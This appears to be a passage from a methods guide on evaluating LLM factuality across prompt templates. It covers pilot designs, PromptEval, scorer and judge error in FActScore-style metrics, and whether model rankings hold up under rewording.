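For biographies the full recipe would also be expensive. A hundred templates and 500 people make 50,000 biographies, and checking every pair of templates for equivalence would take 4,950 comparisons. Messing recommends a small pilot study instead, which crosses the factors that will vary in the real test, estimates their variances and then uses the formula for the variance of the average to compare possible designs. On MMLU, Messing compared three ways to spend the same budget:

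- asking each question three times with one wording
- asking as many different questions as possible with one wording
- following the formula, which first added questions and then added wordings once all 200 questions were in use

Repeating each question made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the formula did. Using one wording for as many questions as possible worked well until the questions ran out. After that, the error stopped falling, and at larger budgets it was about twice the error of the design with several wordings.

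A reasonable pilot for biographies might use eight templates, 50 people and two replies per prompt, for a total of 800 biographies. If the template variance is negligible, the evaluator could use the standard template for the main test and cite the pilot as the reason.

### Estimating many templates at once

An evaluator who wants the whole distribution of scores over dozens of templates does not have to run every combination. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that scores a small share of the template-question pairs and predicts the rest. It picks the pairs so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. It then fits a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how well the template works, $\theta_t$, and how hard the question is, $\beta_q$:

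$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_q)}}$$

If $\theta_t$ is 0.5 and $\beta_q$ is −0.5, the chance is 73%. For a weaker template with $\theta_t$ at 0.2, it is 67%. Each template's score combines the graded answers with predictions for the ungraded ones. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that similar templates get similar estimates.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. Estimating the median took only about 200 graded answers, but estimating the extremes, including the worst case, took more. With 20 templates, PromptEval still did better than simple averages, but by less. With eight biography templates, the gain would probably be too small to justify the added complexity.

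Factual precision is also a fraction, while the basic model is designed for answers that are either right or wrong. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest either a different statistical model or a cut-off that turns each fraction into a pass or a fail. With a cut-off of 60%, biographies with precision of 61% and 95% would count equally as passes. The basic formula also has no term for the effects of particular person-template combinations. These effects average out over many people, but the prediction for one person under an untested template could be far off.

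### What to compute and report

The table shows invented results for one model on the five templates accepted earlier, with all 500 people on each.

| Template | FActScore | Abstention rate | Facts per reply | Score with abstentions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a bio of [name]." | 58.1% | 14% | 35 | 50.0% |
| "Tell me a biography of [name]." | 57.2% | 13% | 37 | 49.8% |
| "Give me a biography of [name]." | 55.9% | 12% | 39 | 49.2% |
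| "Write a biography of [name]." | 54.0% | 6% | 45 | 50.8% |
| "Can you give me a biography of [name]?" | 59.8% | 19% | 33 | 48.4% |

The main result is the mean over templates, 57.0%. It corresponds to the expected accuracy that Faghih and colleagues calculated for short questions. The spread is 5.8 points, and the lowest score is 54.0%.

"Write" has the lowest FActScore, but it also led the model to answer the most requests and give the most facts, and it has the highest score when abstentions count as zero. The polite question has the highest FActScore but the lowest score when abstentions count as zero. The FActScore for "Write" may be low partly because the model answered requests about obscure people that it declined under the other wordings.

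For the confidence interval, the evaluator needs the standard deviation of the template averages ($s_t$), that of each person's average over templates ($s_p$), and that of what is left after removing both ($s_r$). The standard error of the mean is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_t^2}{T} + \frac{s_p^2}{P} - \frac{s_r^2}{TP}}$$

In the example, $s_t$ is 2.2. If $s_p$ is 20.5 and $s_r$ is 10, the standard error is 1.33. Because the standard error is estimated partly from only five templates, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 57.0% ± 2.9 points. If the result is meant to cover only these five templates, the first and last terms drop out and the interval is ±1.8 points. A report should state which interval it gives.

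Abstentions complicate the calculation because they leave missing entries in the table of people and templates. A mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that estimates all the variances together, can handle these gaps. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no variance changed by more than 0.001. But real abstentions are not random, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with abstentions scored as zero and check whether the conclusion changes.

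*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives similar advice, based on tests of 15 small open models with five prompt variants. It recommends reporting the spread across prompts and the scoring procedure along with the score, and treats the raw replies as part of the evidence needed to check a result. For biographies, publishing the replies would also let others recalculate the results with a different rule for abstentions.

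### Why the best score and the spread can mislead

The highest of several scores is partly a result of having tried several times. If template effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator measures each template's average perfectly, the expected results are:

| Number of templates | Expected spread | Expected lead of the best template over the average |
|---|---|---|
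| 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The model is equally sensitive to wording in every row. A study that finds a spread of 10 points over 100 templates has found no more sensitivity than one that finds 4.7 points over five. Maia Polo and colleagues found an average spread of about 10 points within individual MMLU subjects using 100 templates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The lowest score also depends on the number of templates, and tends to fall as the evaluator adds more. A report of either the spread or the lowest score should therefore include the number of templates. The standard deviation is better for comparing studies because it does not grow with the number of templates.

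Measurement error widens the spread further. In the worked example's divided design, five templates with identical true averages would still show a spread of about 5 points, because each template is used for a different 100 people. In the full crossing, where every template is used for every person, the spread would be about 1 point.

The same error inflates the best score. With the divided design, the best of five templates would appear to lead the average by about 3.5 points, but its expected lead on a new set of people would be only about 1.6. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions changed, especially on small budgets. It proposes choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus an allowance for its uncertainty. This suits someone who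 needs one good template for a product. To report how well that template does, they should score it again on people not used to choose it.

Publishing only the best score also rewards whoever tries the most variants. Messing gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, where $K$ is the number of attempts. The multiplier is about 2 for 27 attempts, the number Messing chose because Meta had privately tested that many variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. If an LLM judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, publishing the best of 27 would add an estimated 41 points to a model's rating at a typical number of votes. Averaging over five prompts and three judges would cut the gain to 7 points. The prompts in that calculation are instructions to the judge, but trying 27 biography templates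 and publishing the highest FActScore inflates the result in the same way.

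## Separating the effect of wording from error in the scoring

One template may score higher than another even though the model was no more accurate with it. The two templates may have produced replies of different length or layout, which the LLM judge split and checked differently. Requesting biographies of more people does not remove this error, because it favours the same template each time.

### How the form of a reply can change its score

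Suppose two replies about the same person give the same ten details, eight of them correct. If the judge lists all ten separately for the first reply, that reply's precision is 80%. If the second reply puts three of the correct details in one clause and the judge counts them as a single fact, its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, even though the two replies are equally accurate.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured how the method of splitting biographies into facts affects FActScore. It reused the 2023 study's biographies of 500 people by twelve models and split them in several ways. The average FActScore was 35.3% with the original splitting prompt, 33.0% with another study's instruction and examples, and 24.1% with a grammar parser. GPT-4 scored 3.7 points above ChatGPT with the original prompt but 1.2 points below it with the parser.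 The parser split the text poorly, with only 86% of its facts matching the sentence they came from, compared with 97% for the original prompt.

That experiment kept the text the same and changed the splitter. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) is closer to a template test, which changes the text and keeps the splitter the same. It altered summaries without changing their meaning and rescored them. The scores from all six automatic metrics changed to some degree, although MiniCheck's changed very little.

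Lists and repetition are a particular problem when scoring biographies. Amatya and colleagues found that their scorer treated each bare song title in a list as a supported claim and counted near-identical claims separately. *TriQua* (2026) describes a related problem with a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won at the club Corinthians. Splitting the sentence can produce two copies of the claim that he played for Corinthians, one for each trophy, so TriQua removes the duplicates. If requests for a "biography" led to more lists than requests for a "bio", the resulting biographies could score higher without being more accurate.

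Refusals can distort a score even more. One reply that Amatya and colleagues collected opened with a disclaimer that the model might have no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. More than 93% of its claims had support, but almost none were about Suarez. A template that produced more replies like this would look more accurate.

Plain refusals also affect the score. Wanner and colleagues got 52.2% for ChatGPT, while Min and colleagues had published 60.4% for the same biographies. Wanner and colleagues used a different model to split the text into facts, but they also left the refusals in, which is the more likely cause of the difference. The score of Alpaca 65B, which never refused, changed by only 0.6 points. When they dropped "facts" that the original sentence did not support, which would remove much of what the splitter extracts from a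 refusal, ChatGPT's score rose to 59.9%.

### A test of the scorer on 490 biographies

An October 2026 study by Amatya and colleagues gives the fullest picture of how large scoring effects can be. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for making models more factual, then compared the results with the original model on the same 490 biographies. They scored the biographies with VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against ten web search results. None of the five methods raised precision significantly, and several scoring choices changed the results more than any method did.

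In two runs on the same replies, the scorer returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The differences may be small, because most models' lists had 24 to 30 claims and a single reworded claim makes two lists different. Average scores vary less than individual scores. In *ListQA* (2026), an LLM judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times, and no model's average varied by more than 0.17 points, although 10% to 14% of the individual scores changed. Averages over fewer items vary more. *MÖVE* (2026) had a judge score 200 items per task ten times and reports 95% intervals between 0.9 and 2.1 points wide, about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models.

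Amatya and colleagues also used a language model to remove claims irrelevant to the request, such as general remarks about garden designers. The table shows precision before and after these claims were removed. It omits one method whose replies were a single short sentence.

| Training method | All claims | Relevant claims only | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 6.8 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 5.9 |
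| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 4.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 4.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 4.4 |

The untrained model dropped from first place to fourth, although most of these differences are too small to be statistically significant. Switching the evidence from web search to Wikipedia had a larger effect, lowering the untrained model's score to 14.0%. The Wikipedia article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. The switch also moved FactGRPO and FLAME above the untrained model.

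These scoring effects are large compared with any likely template effect. Rewording short factual questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, and an extra 30 words would lower the scores of GPT-4o's biographies by less than one point. But scoring errors distort the comparison between templates only when they affect the templates unequally. A scorer that takes 20 points off every template leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The relevance filter took 2.7 points more from the untrained model than from FactGRPO, enough to turn the untrained model's 0.9-point lead into a 1.8-point deficit. I would expect a smaller distortion between two templates given to one model, because the replies should be more similar than those from two differently trained models. Even a one-point distortion matters, though, if the template effect is only one or two points.

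Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. VeriScore's labels matched theirs on 84% of the claims they agreed on. People agreed with 97% of its decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. For the relevance filter, they agreed with 99% of decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of decisions to remove one. The falls in the table are therefore upper bounds.

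An evaluator can use figures like these to correct a score. If $m$ is the measured precision, $c$ the share of accepted facts that people confirm, and $w$ the share of rejected facts that people find to be supported after all, then

$$\text{corrected precision} = m\,c + (1 - m)\,w$$

For the untrained model this gives 0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35, or about 57% instead of 35%. This is a rough figure because the hand-checked claims included some from other kinds of request, and the two researchers agreed with each other on just 78% of claims. Still, the result depends heavily on $w$. If one template leads the model to mention more obscure details, a search will miss more of the true ones, and that template's score will be too low.

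### How well three scorers agree with people

Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic scorers on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

| Scorer | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per reply | Minutes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
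| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page does not support the fact | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks facts against a single Wikipedia article, which leaves out a lot. The article on the actor Lanny Flaherty omits the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected a correct statement about who directed it. FActScore also checks each fact alone, and "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is impossible to judge without knowing which film is meant. SAFE and BAFE rewrite such facts to name the film.

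The comparison favours scorers that search the web, since the human judges could search it too. FActScore was originally designed to measure support in Wikipedia, and by that standard it is right to mark a correct fact as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it. Zhao and colleagues also designed BAFE themselves, and its lead over SAFE is about 38 facts.

Zhao and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the GPT-4o replies they studied. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant claims in roughly two-fifths of the biographies they studied. The difference in models probably explains the disagreement, since Amatya and colleagues used a much smaller model that had little information about many of the people.

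A scorer can have high agreement with people and still be biased for or against some templates. For example, it could be right 89% of the time but make most of its errors on long replies. A scorer that is right 70% of the time, with the same error rates for every template, would rank the templates correctly but make the gaps between them look smaller.

### The wording of the judge's own instructions

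An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so wording can affect the verdicts as well as the biographies. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, tested this by giving five judge models five equivalent wordings of each judging prompt, across 12 datasets and six types of judging task, for a total of 825 conditions. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

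Judges that received the same prompt five times had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the values in its main results table average 0.40. Human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80. The drop depended heavily on the task. Kappa averaged 0.28 for rating open-ended replies out of ten, but 0.69 for deciding whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, which is the task most like checking a biography. Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked first. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o's rank among four models ranged from first to third.

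*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found smaller effects. The researchers sent each item to a judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another, to subtract the judge's disagreement with itself. For true-or-false verdicts on factual statements, typical wordings were "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After the subtraction, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 points across 24 judges. The loss was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14.0 for Magistral Small. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, the average loss was 18.1 points, but it fell to 7.4 when the researchers reduced the scale to high or low.

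The two studies' results differ partly because they use different measures. If a judge answers "yes" to 95% of items, two sets of verdicts can match on nearly every item and still have a low kappa. Neither study's figure shows how much an average score would change, because opposite changes in verdicts can cancel out. *JudgeSense* also presented statements without evidence, and a judge given the right Wikipedia passage may be more consistent.

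Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. One DeepSeek judge gave the same prompt the same coherence rating only 63% of the time. Its agreement was already so low that rewording could reduce it little further, and the apparent drop was 0.2 points. They therefore draw no conclusions from results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgement 20 times to reduce noise, but two equivalent prompts still produced different majority verdicts on several of its ten questions.

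The instruction for splitting a biography seems to matter less than the examples that come with it. When Wanner and colleagues changed the instruction and kept the examples, the average FActScore fell only from 35.3% to 34.9%.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes running all five wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them agree. On one dataset, this gave a correlation of 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.54 for a simple average of the five. But on tasks with more than two possible answers, about 41% of items had no majority, and the remaining items were probably the easier ones. The researchers also trained a small model to predict when the first verdict would stand, which cut the average number of judgements from five to about two.

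Taking the majority verdict across several wordings would probably add little to a biography test. On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording already gave the majority verdict 94.7% of the time. The researchers also did not compare their method with asking the question five times in the same wording, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

### Checking whether a template effect is real

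An evaluator can look for scoring errors in five steps:

1. Freeze the scorer's model version, prompts, settings and rules, and store the evidence for each person.
2. Score the replies to all templates together, in random order and with the template hidden.
3. Rescore a random sample of replies.
4. Have people check facts from the highest- and lowest-scoring templates.
5. Compare the verdicts on facts that appear in more than one reply about the same person.

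The rules in the first step can affect scores as much as the choice of model. On general factual requests, one model that Amatya and colleagues tested usually gave replies with no checkable claims. Its precision was 10.1% if those replies counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out. The target number of facts used to measure recall also needs to stay fixed. When the researchers set it from the median reply in a group of models, changing the group moved the F1 of identical replies by more than 10 points.

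Scoring the replies to all templates together prevents a change in the scorer or the search results from affecting one template more than another. In a separate test with SAFE, Amatya and colleagues scored the same model twice on 64 prompts and got results 1.5 points apart, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +5.0. Their first comparison of two models had shown a gain of 2.7 points, which they could not trust with that much noise. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts with the same evidence and again found a gain of 2.7 points, this time with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2. If a scorer needs to see the request, as a relevance check does, the evaluator should show it the same standard request with every reply.

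Scoring the same biographies twice shows how much of a gap between templates could be random scorer noise. Suppose the difference between a biography's two scores has a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in each score is then $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5 points, and it adds only $3.5\sqrt{2/500}$, or about 0.2 points, to the standard error of the difference between two templates over 500 people. Noise that small could not explain a two-point gap between the templates' averages, though scorer noise could easily explain a two-point gap between two individual biographies. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found a similar contrast when a DeepSeek model graded short answers. The model's averaged scores were almost perfectly consistent between runs, but individual scores matched exactly only 72% of the time.

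It is also worth rescoring part of the sample with a reworded judge prompt, using the four-way design from *JudgeSense*. The evaluator should check whether the gap between templates changes, since a shift that affects every template equally doesn't alter the comparison between them.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that averaging more judgements reduces their variance but not their bias. People therefore need to check a sample of the facts, including both accepted and rejected ones. They should see each fact with its surrounding sentences and the stored evidence, but not the template or the automatic verdict.

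Suppose "Give me" scores 58% and "Write" scores 54%. People confirm 97% of the accepted facts under both templates, but they find support for 20% of the rejected facts under "Give me" and 28% under "Write". The formula above then gives corrected scores of 64.7% and 65.3%, so the four-point gap came entirely from scoring error.

This check needs a large sample. With 200 accepted and 200 rejected facts from each template, the corrected gap in this example would be uncertain by about four points either way. With 1,000 of each, the uncertainty would still be almost two points. Facts from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

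Comparing the same facts across replies takes less work and can detect smaller errors. If two replies about Marie Curie both give Warsaw as the birthplace, the scorer has the same evidence for each and should give both the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, one of them is a scoring error. With 15 shared facts for each of 500 people, the evaluator has 7,500 pairs. If the scorer accepts 80% of these facts in replies to "Give me" and 78% in replies to "Write", the form of the reply is affecting the verdicts. A language model can find the matching facts, but the evaluator should check some of the matches by hand.

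Human checks are most useful for details that only one reply contains, because comparing shared facts can't test those details. The comparison also misses splitting errors, so the evaluator should merge duplicates and look for facts that the judge has left joined together. If the gap remains after these corrections, it probably comes from a difference in what the model wrote.

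## Whether comparisons between models survive rewording

A template that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves their ranking as it was. A template that suits one model better than another can reverse it. Write $S_{mt}$ for the average score of model $m$ under template $t$:

$$S_{mt} = \mu_m + \tau_t + \gamma_{mt}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's average over templates, $\tau_t$ is the template effect that all the models share, and $\gamma_{mt}$ is the model-template interaction. Subtracting model B's score from model A's under the same template removes the shared effect:

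$$S_{At} - S_{Bt} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\gamma_{At} - \gamma_{Bt})$$

Model B outscores model A whenever the template favours B over A by more than A's overall lead. If the interactions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models' interactions has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A one-point lead would then reverse with 24% of templates, a two-point lead with 8%, and a five-point lead with almost none. These figures don't depend on the size of the shared effect.

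### What the large studies found

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only their layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two layouts, but the median spread in accuracy over ten layouts was 7.5 points.

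They also counted how often a lead reversed. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, it trailed by at least two points under another layout about 14% of the time. The rate was the same for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both opposing results were statistically significant on 1,000 examples. A standard significance test accounts for the choice of examples but not the choice of layout, so it can support two opposite rankings.

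In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions themselves. Their evaluation covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 drafted paraphrases and a person removed the faulty ones, which left about 200 wordings per task. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the model rankings agreed across wordings. W is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one instruction and ninth under another.

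On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a task with 175 wordings has over 15,000 pairs and each wording had at most 100 test examples. Some contradictory pairs could easily turn up by chance among models of similar ability. Kendall's W is a better guide because it uses every wording.

One of their examples is a clear model-template interaction. When the instruction was to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, Flan-T5-large got 54% right and the larger Flan-T5-XL got 19%. When "excludes" became "lacks", Flan-T5-large fell to 12% and Flan-T5-XL rose to 81%. (All four figures are multiples of 1/26, which would fit a test with one question per letter of the alphabet. Each is therefore rough, but chance could hardly produce swings of 42 and 62 points.)

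Changing "create" to "write" is a closer parallel to rewording a biography request. For 12 of the 16 models, this changed the model's average by five points or less. But it raised Falcon-Instruct's average by 14 points and lowered Vicuna-13B's by 10, so a ranking that included either model could have changed substantially.

The ranking of models also depends on how an evaluator combines scores across wordings. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct and Vicuna-13B ranked first, at 74%, when each model was scored on its best wording, but they averaged only 17% and 15% across all wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score for someone building a product around one fixed template, and the average for a developer reporting how good a new model is. An evaluator needs the average to claim that one model is more factual than another.

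### Worst-case wordings for open-ended requests

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested models on the kind of open-ended requests people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them. An LLM judge estimated how often each model's reply beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows four of the seven models.

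| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 wordings | Worst wording per request | Best wording per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

Llama-2-70B-chat's worst and best results are 45.5 points apart, but no single style of wording would produce either, because Cao and colleagues picked the worst and best wordings separately for each request after seeing the results. The gap also grows with the number of wordings, as any range does, from 16.3 points with two to 33.6 with five and 45.5 with eleven. These gaps are almost exactly what we would expect if each request's scores across wordings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

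Much of this variation cancels out over many requests. Using the average over all eleven wordings instead of the original wording changed each of the seven models' scores by between 1 and 6 points. Even so, Llama-2-70B-chat scores higher than Gemma-1.1-7b on the original wording but lower on the average.

Related models rarely shared the same worst wording for a request, and did so only slightly more often than expected by chance. The three Llama models shared a worst wording for 2% of requests, compared with 0.8% expected at random. The two Gemma models shared one for 13%, compared with 9% at random. Strong interactions between model and wording would produce this pattern, but so would random variation in single replies and verdicts, and these figures cannot distinguish between the two.

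### The argument that rigid scoring caused much of the problem

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that prompt sensitivity in these studies came largely from how answers were scored. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities of the answer options, or search the reply for an answer in a fixed form. Such a search can mark a correct answer wrong if the prompt template leads the model to phrase it differently.

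To test this, the study ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared rigid scoring with an LLM judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The table shows how closely the models' rankings agreed between templates, where 1 is perfect agreement.

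| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

MATH is the exception because its rigid scorer already accepts equivalent expressions. The same change of scoring also cut the standard deviation of an older model, Llama-2-7B, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement is not due only to newer models being steadier.

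These results undermine the largest numbers from 2023 and 2024. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by its most probable answer option, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact text matching for two of their three benchmarks. Some disagreement remains when a judge scores the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the four open-weight models' rankings correlated at only 0.50. Adding three proprietary models raised this to 0.90, probably because they scored well above the others, and a large gap is hard to reverse. A high correlation across a mixed group of models can therefore hide an unstable order among models with similar scores.

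SimpleQA's correlation of 0.81 also allows for some changes in ranking. With seven models, the correlation is 0.82 if two models two places apart swap positions and one neighbouring pair also swaps. The SimpleQA templates were also a mild test, because they put a sentence such as "Put your analytical lens on and dive into the inquiry below" before each question and left the question itself unchanged.

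Human markers broadly confirmed the judge's results. GPT-4.1-mini answered 88% of 50 SimpleQA questions either correctly under all 12 templates or wrongly under all 12. For Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52%. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fits the 88% figure much better than the 52%.

The argument applies only partly to biographies. A biography scorer already uses an LLM judge and has no answer letter to misread, although it can make the other errors described in the previous section. The free-form benchmarks also require short final answers, whereas rewording a biography request can change the response's length, its coverage and whether the model answers at all, and a better scorer would not remove those changes.

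### Rankings of current models on long replies

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, November 2026) tests rewording on long texts from current models. Ten models described an alien creature, and three LLM judges counted how many of ten biological features, such as how it moves, differed from life on Earth. The judges agreed closely, so rigid scoring cannot explain the results.

The researchers collected 30 replies per model to the standard wording and 10 to each of five other wordings. The table shows each model's score out of ten, with its rank in brackets, for three wordings: "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet", "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" and "Envision a creature found on an alien world". All three also asked for a detailed description.

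| Model | "Imagine" | "Picture" | "Envision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 6.88 (1) | 8.83 (1) | 6.50 (1) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 (2) | 7.40 (4) | 5.27 (2) |
| Qwen3.8 | 4.54 (4) | 7.63 (3) | 3.47 (9) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 (5) | 6.57 (7) | 3.93 (8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 (9) | 4.10 (9) | 4.27 (5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 (10) | 3.43 (10) | 1.80 (10) |
| Average of all ten models | 4.10 | 6.48 | 4.34 |

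Rewording the prompt can change how models rank even when it barely changes their average score. Switching from "Imagine" to "Envision" moved the average by only 0.2 points, but the rankings under the two wordings correlated at 0.66. Qwen3.8 fell from fourth to ninth, and GPT-6 Astra rose from ninth to fifth. The rankings were more stable between "Imagine" and "Picture", with a correlation of 0.88, although "Picture" raised every model's score, by 2.4 points on average.

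Some of these changes are sampling noise. Qwen3.8's replies vary so much that its fall of 1.1 points is only 1.3 times the standard error. GPT-6 Astra's rise of 1.2 points is about three times the standard error, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, it stands out partly because there are many comparisons to choose from.

The formula at the start of this section can separate the effects in all sixty published averages. The shared template effect has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The interaction's standard deviation appears to be 0.7 points, but falls to about 0.5 after subtracting the expected sampling noise, assuming that replies vary as much under the other wordings as under the standard one. At that size, a model with a true lead of one point would fall behind under roughly 9% of wordings.

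Across all 15 pairs of wordings, the median rank correlation was 0.75 and the median difference in scores was 1.21 points. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen conclude that users of the benchmark should keep the exact wording, but doing so also keeps any advantage that wording gives to particular models.

Not all of the wordings would pass the equivalence check for biography templates. A plant is an organism but not usually a creature, so the "Picture" wording allows a broader range of answers, which may explain some of the rise. A model also has much more freedom when it invents an alien than when it recounts a real person's life. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how much wording changes biography scores. The study does show that using an LLM judge and a current model is not enough to keep rankings from depending on wording.

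### Rankings built from pairwise verdicts

Some evaluators have a judge choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. The verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so that no ranking fits all three.

Huang and colleagues use rewording to reduce this problem. For each version of a prompt, they build a graph of which model beat which and count the cycles of three or four models. They drop the versions with too many cycles, then fit a standard ranking model to the rest. In the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, each model has a strength $\theta$, and

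$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

If A's strength is 0.5 higher than B's, A should win 62% of the time. Strengths put the models in a single order, so verdicts with many cycles can distort the estimates.

The filter does not use information about which model scores higher, so it is not designed to favour any model. An evaluator who wants to know whether the ranking holds under ordinary rewording should also publish the ranking from all versions of the request.

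Under a single template, each model has one FActScore, so the models can be ranked from highest to lowest. Comparing each pair of models by which one scores higher on more templates can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three templates rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two templates, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Ranking the models by their average score across templates avoids such cycles.

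### Models trained on the benchmark's own sentence

Training can make the effect of a request template differ between models in a way that favours one model in every published comparison. Gong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to meet a requested level of factual precision. They removed the lowest-confidence facts from the model's own biographies until the rest met the target, then trained the model on the results. Each request combined "Tell me a bio of [name]" with an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident".

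They then tested the model on 183 new people with the same sentence. With a 90% target, the share of biographies that met it rose from 3.8% before training to 12.6% afterwards. With a 100% target, the share rose from zero to 23.6%.

The gain shows that what the model learned carries over to new people. It may have learned to leave out doubtful facts whenever a user asks for a biography at a stated confidence, or only when the request uses that particular sentence. Both would give the same results on the 183 people, because only the names were new.

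Held-out templates, which the developer keeps out of training, can tell the two apart. Here is an invented example:

| | "Tell me a bio of [name]" | Held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore before training | 35% | 34% |
| FActScore after training | 47% | 39% |
| Gain | 12 points | 5 points |

Five points of the model's improvement survive rewording, and the other seven are an artefact of the trained prompt. Averaging over five templates that include the trained one would still leave a fifth of that artefact, or 1.4 points, in the result. A test like that of Gong and colleagues also needs held-out wordings of the confidence instruction, because that instruction also stayed the same apart from the percentage.

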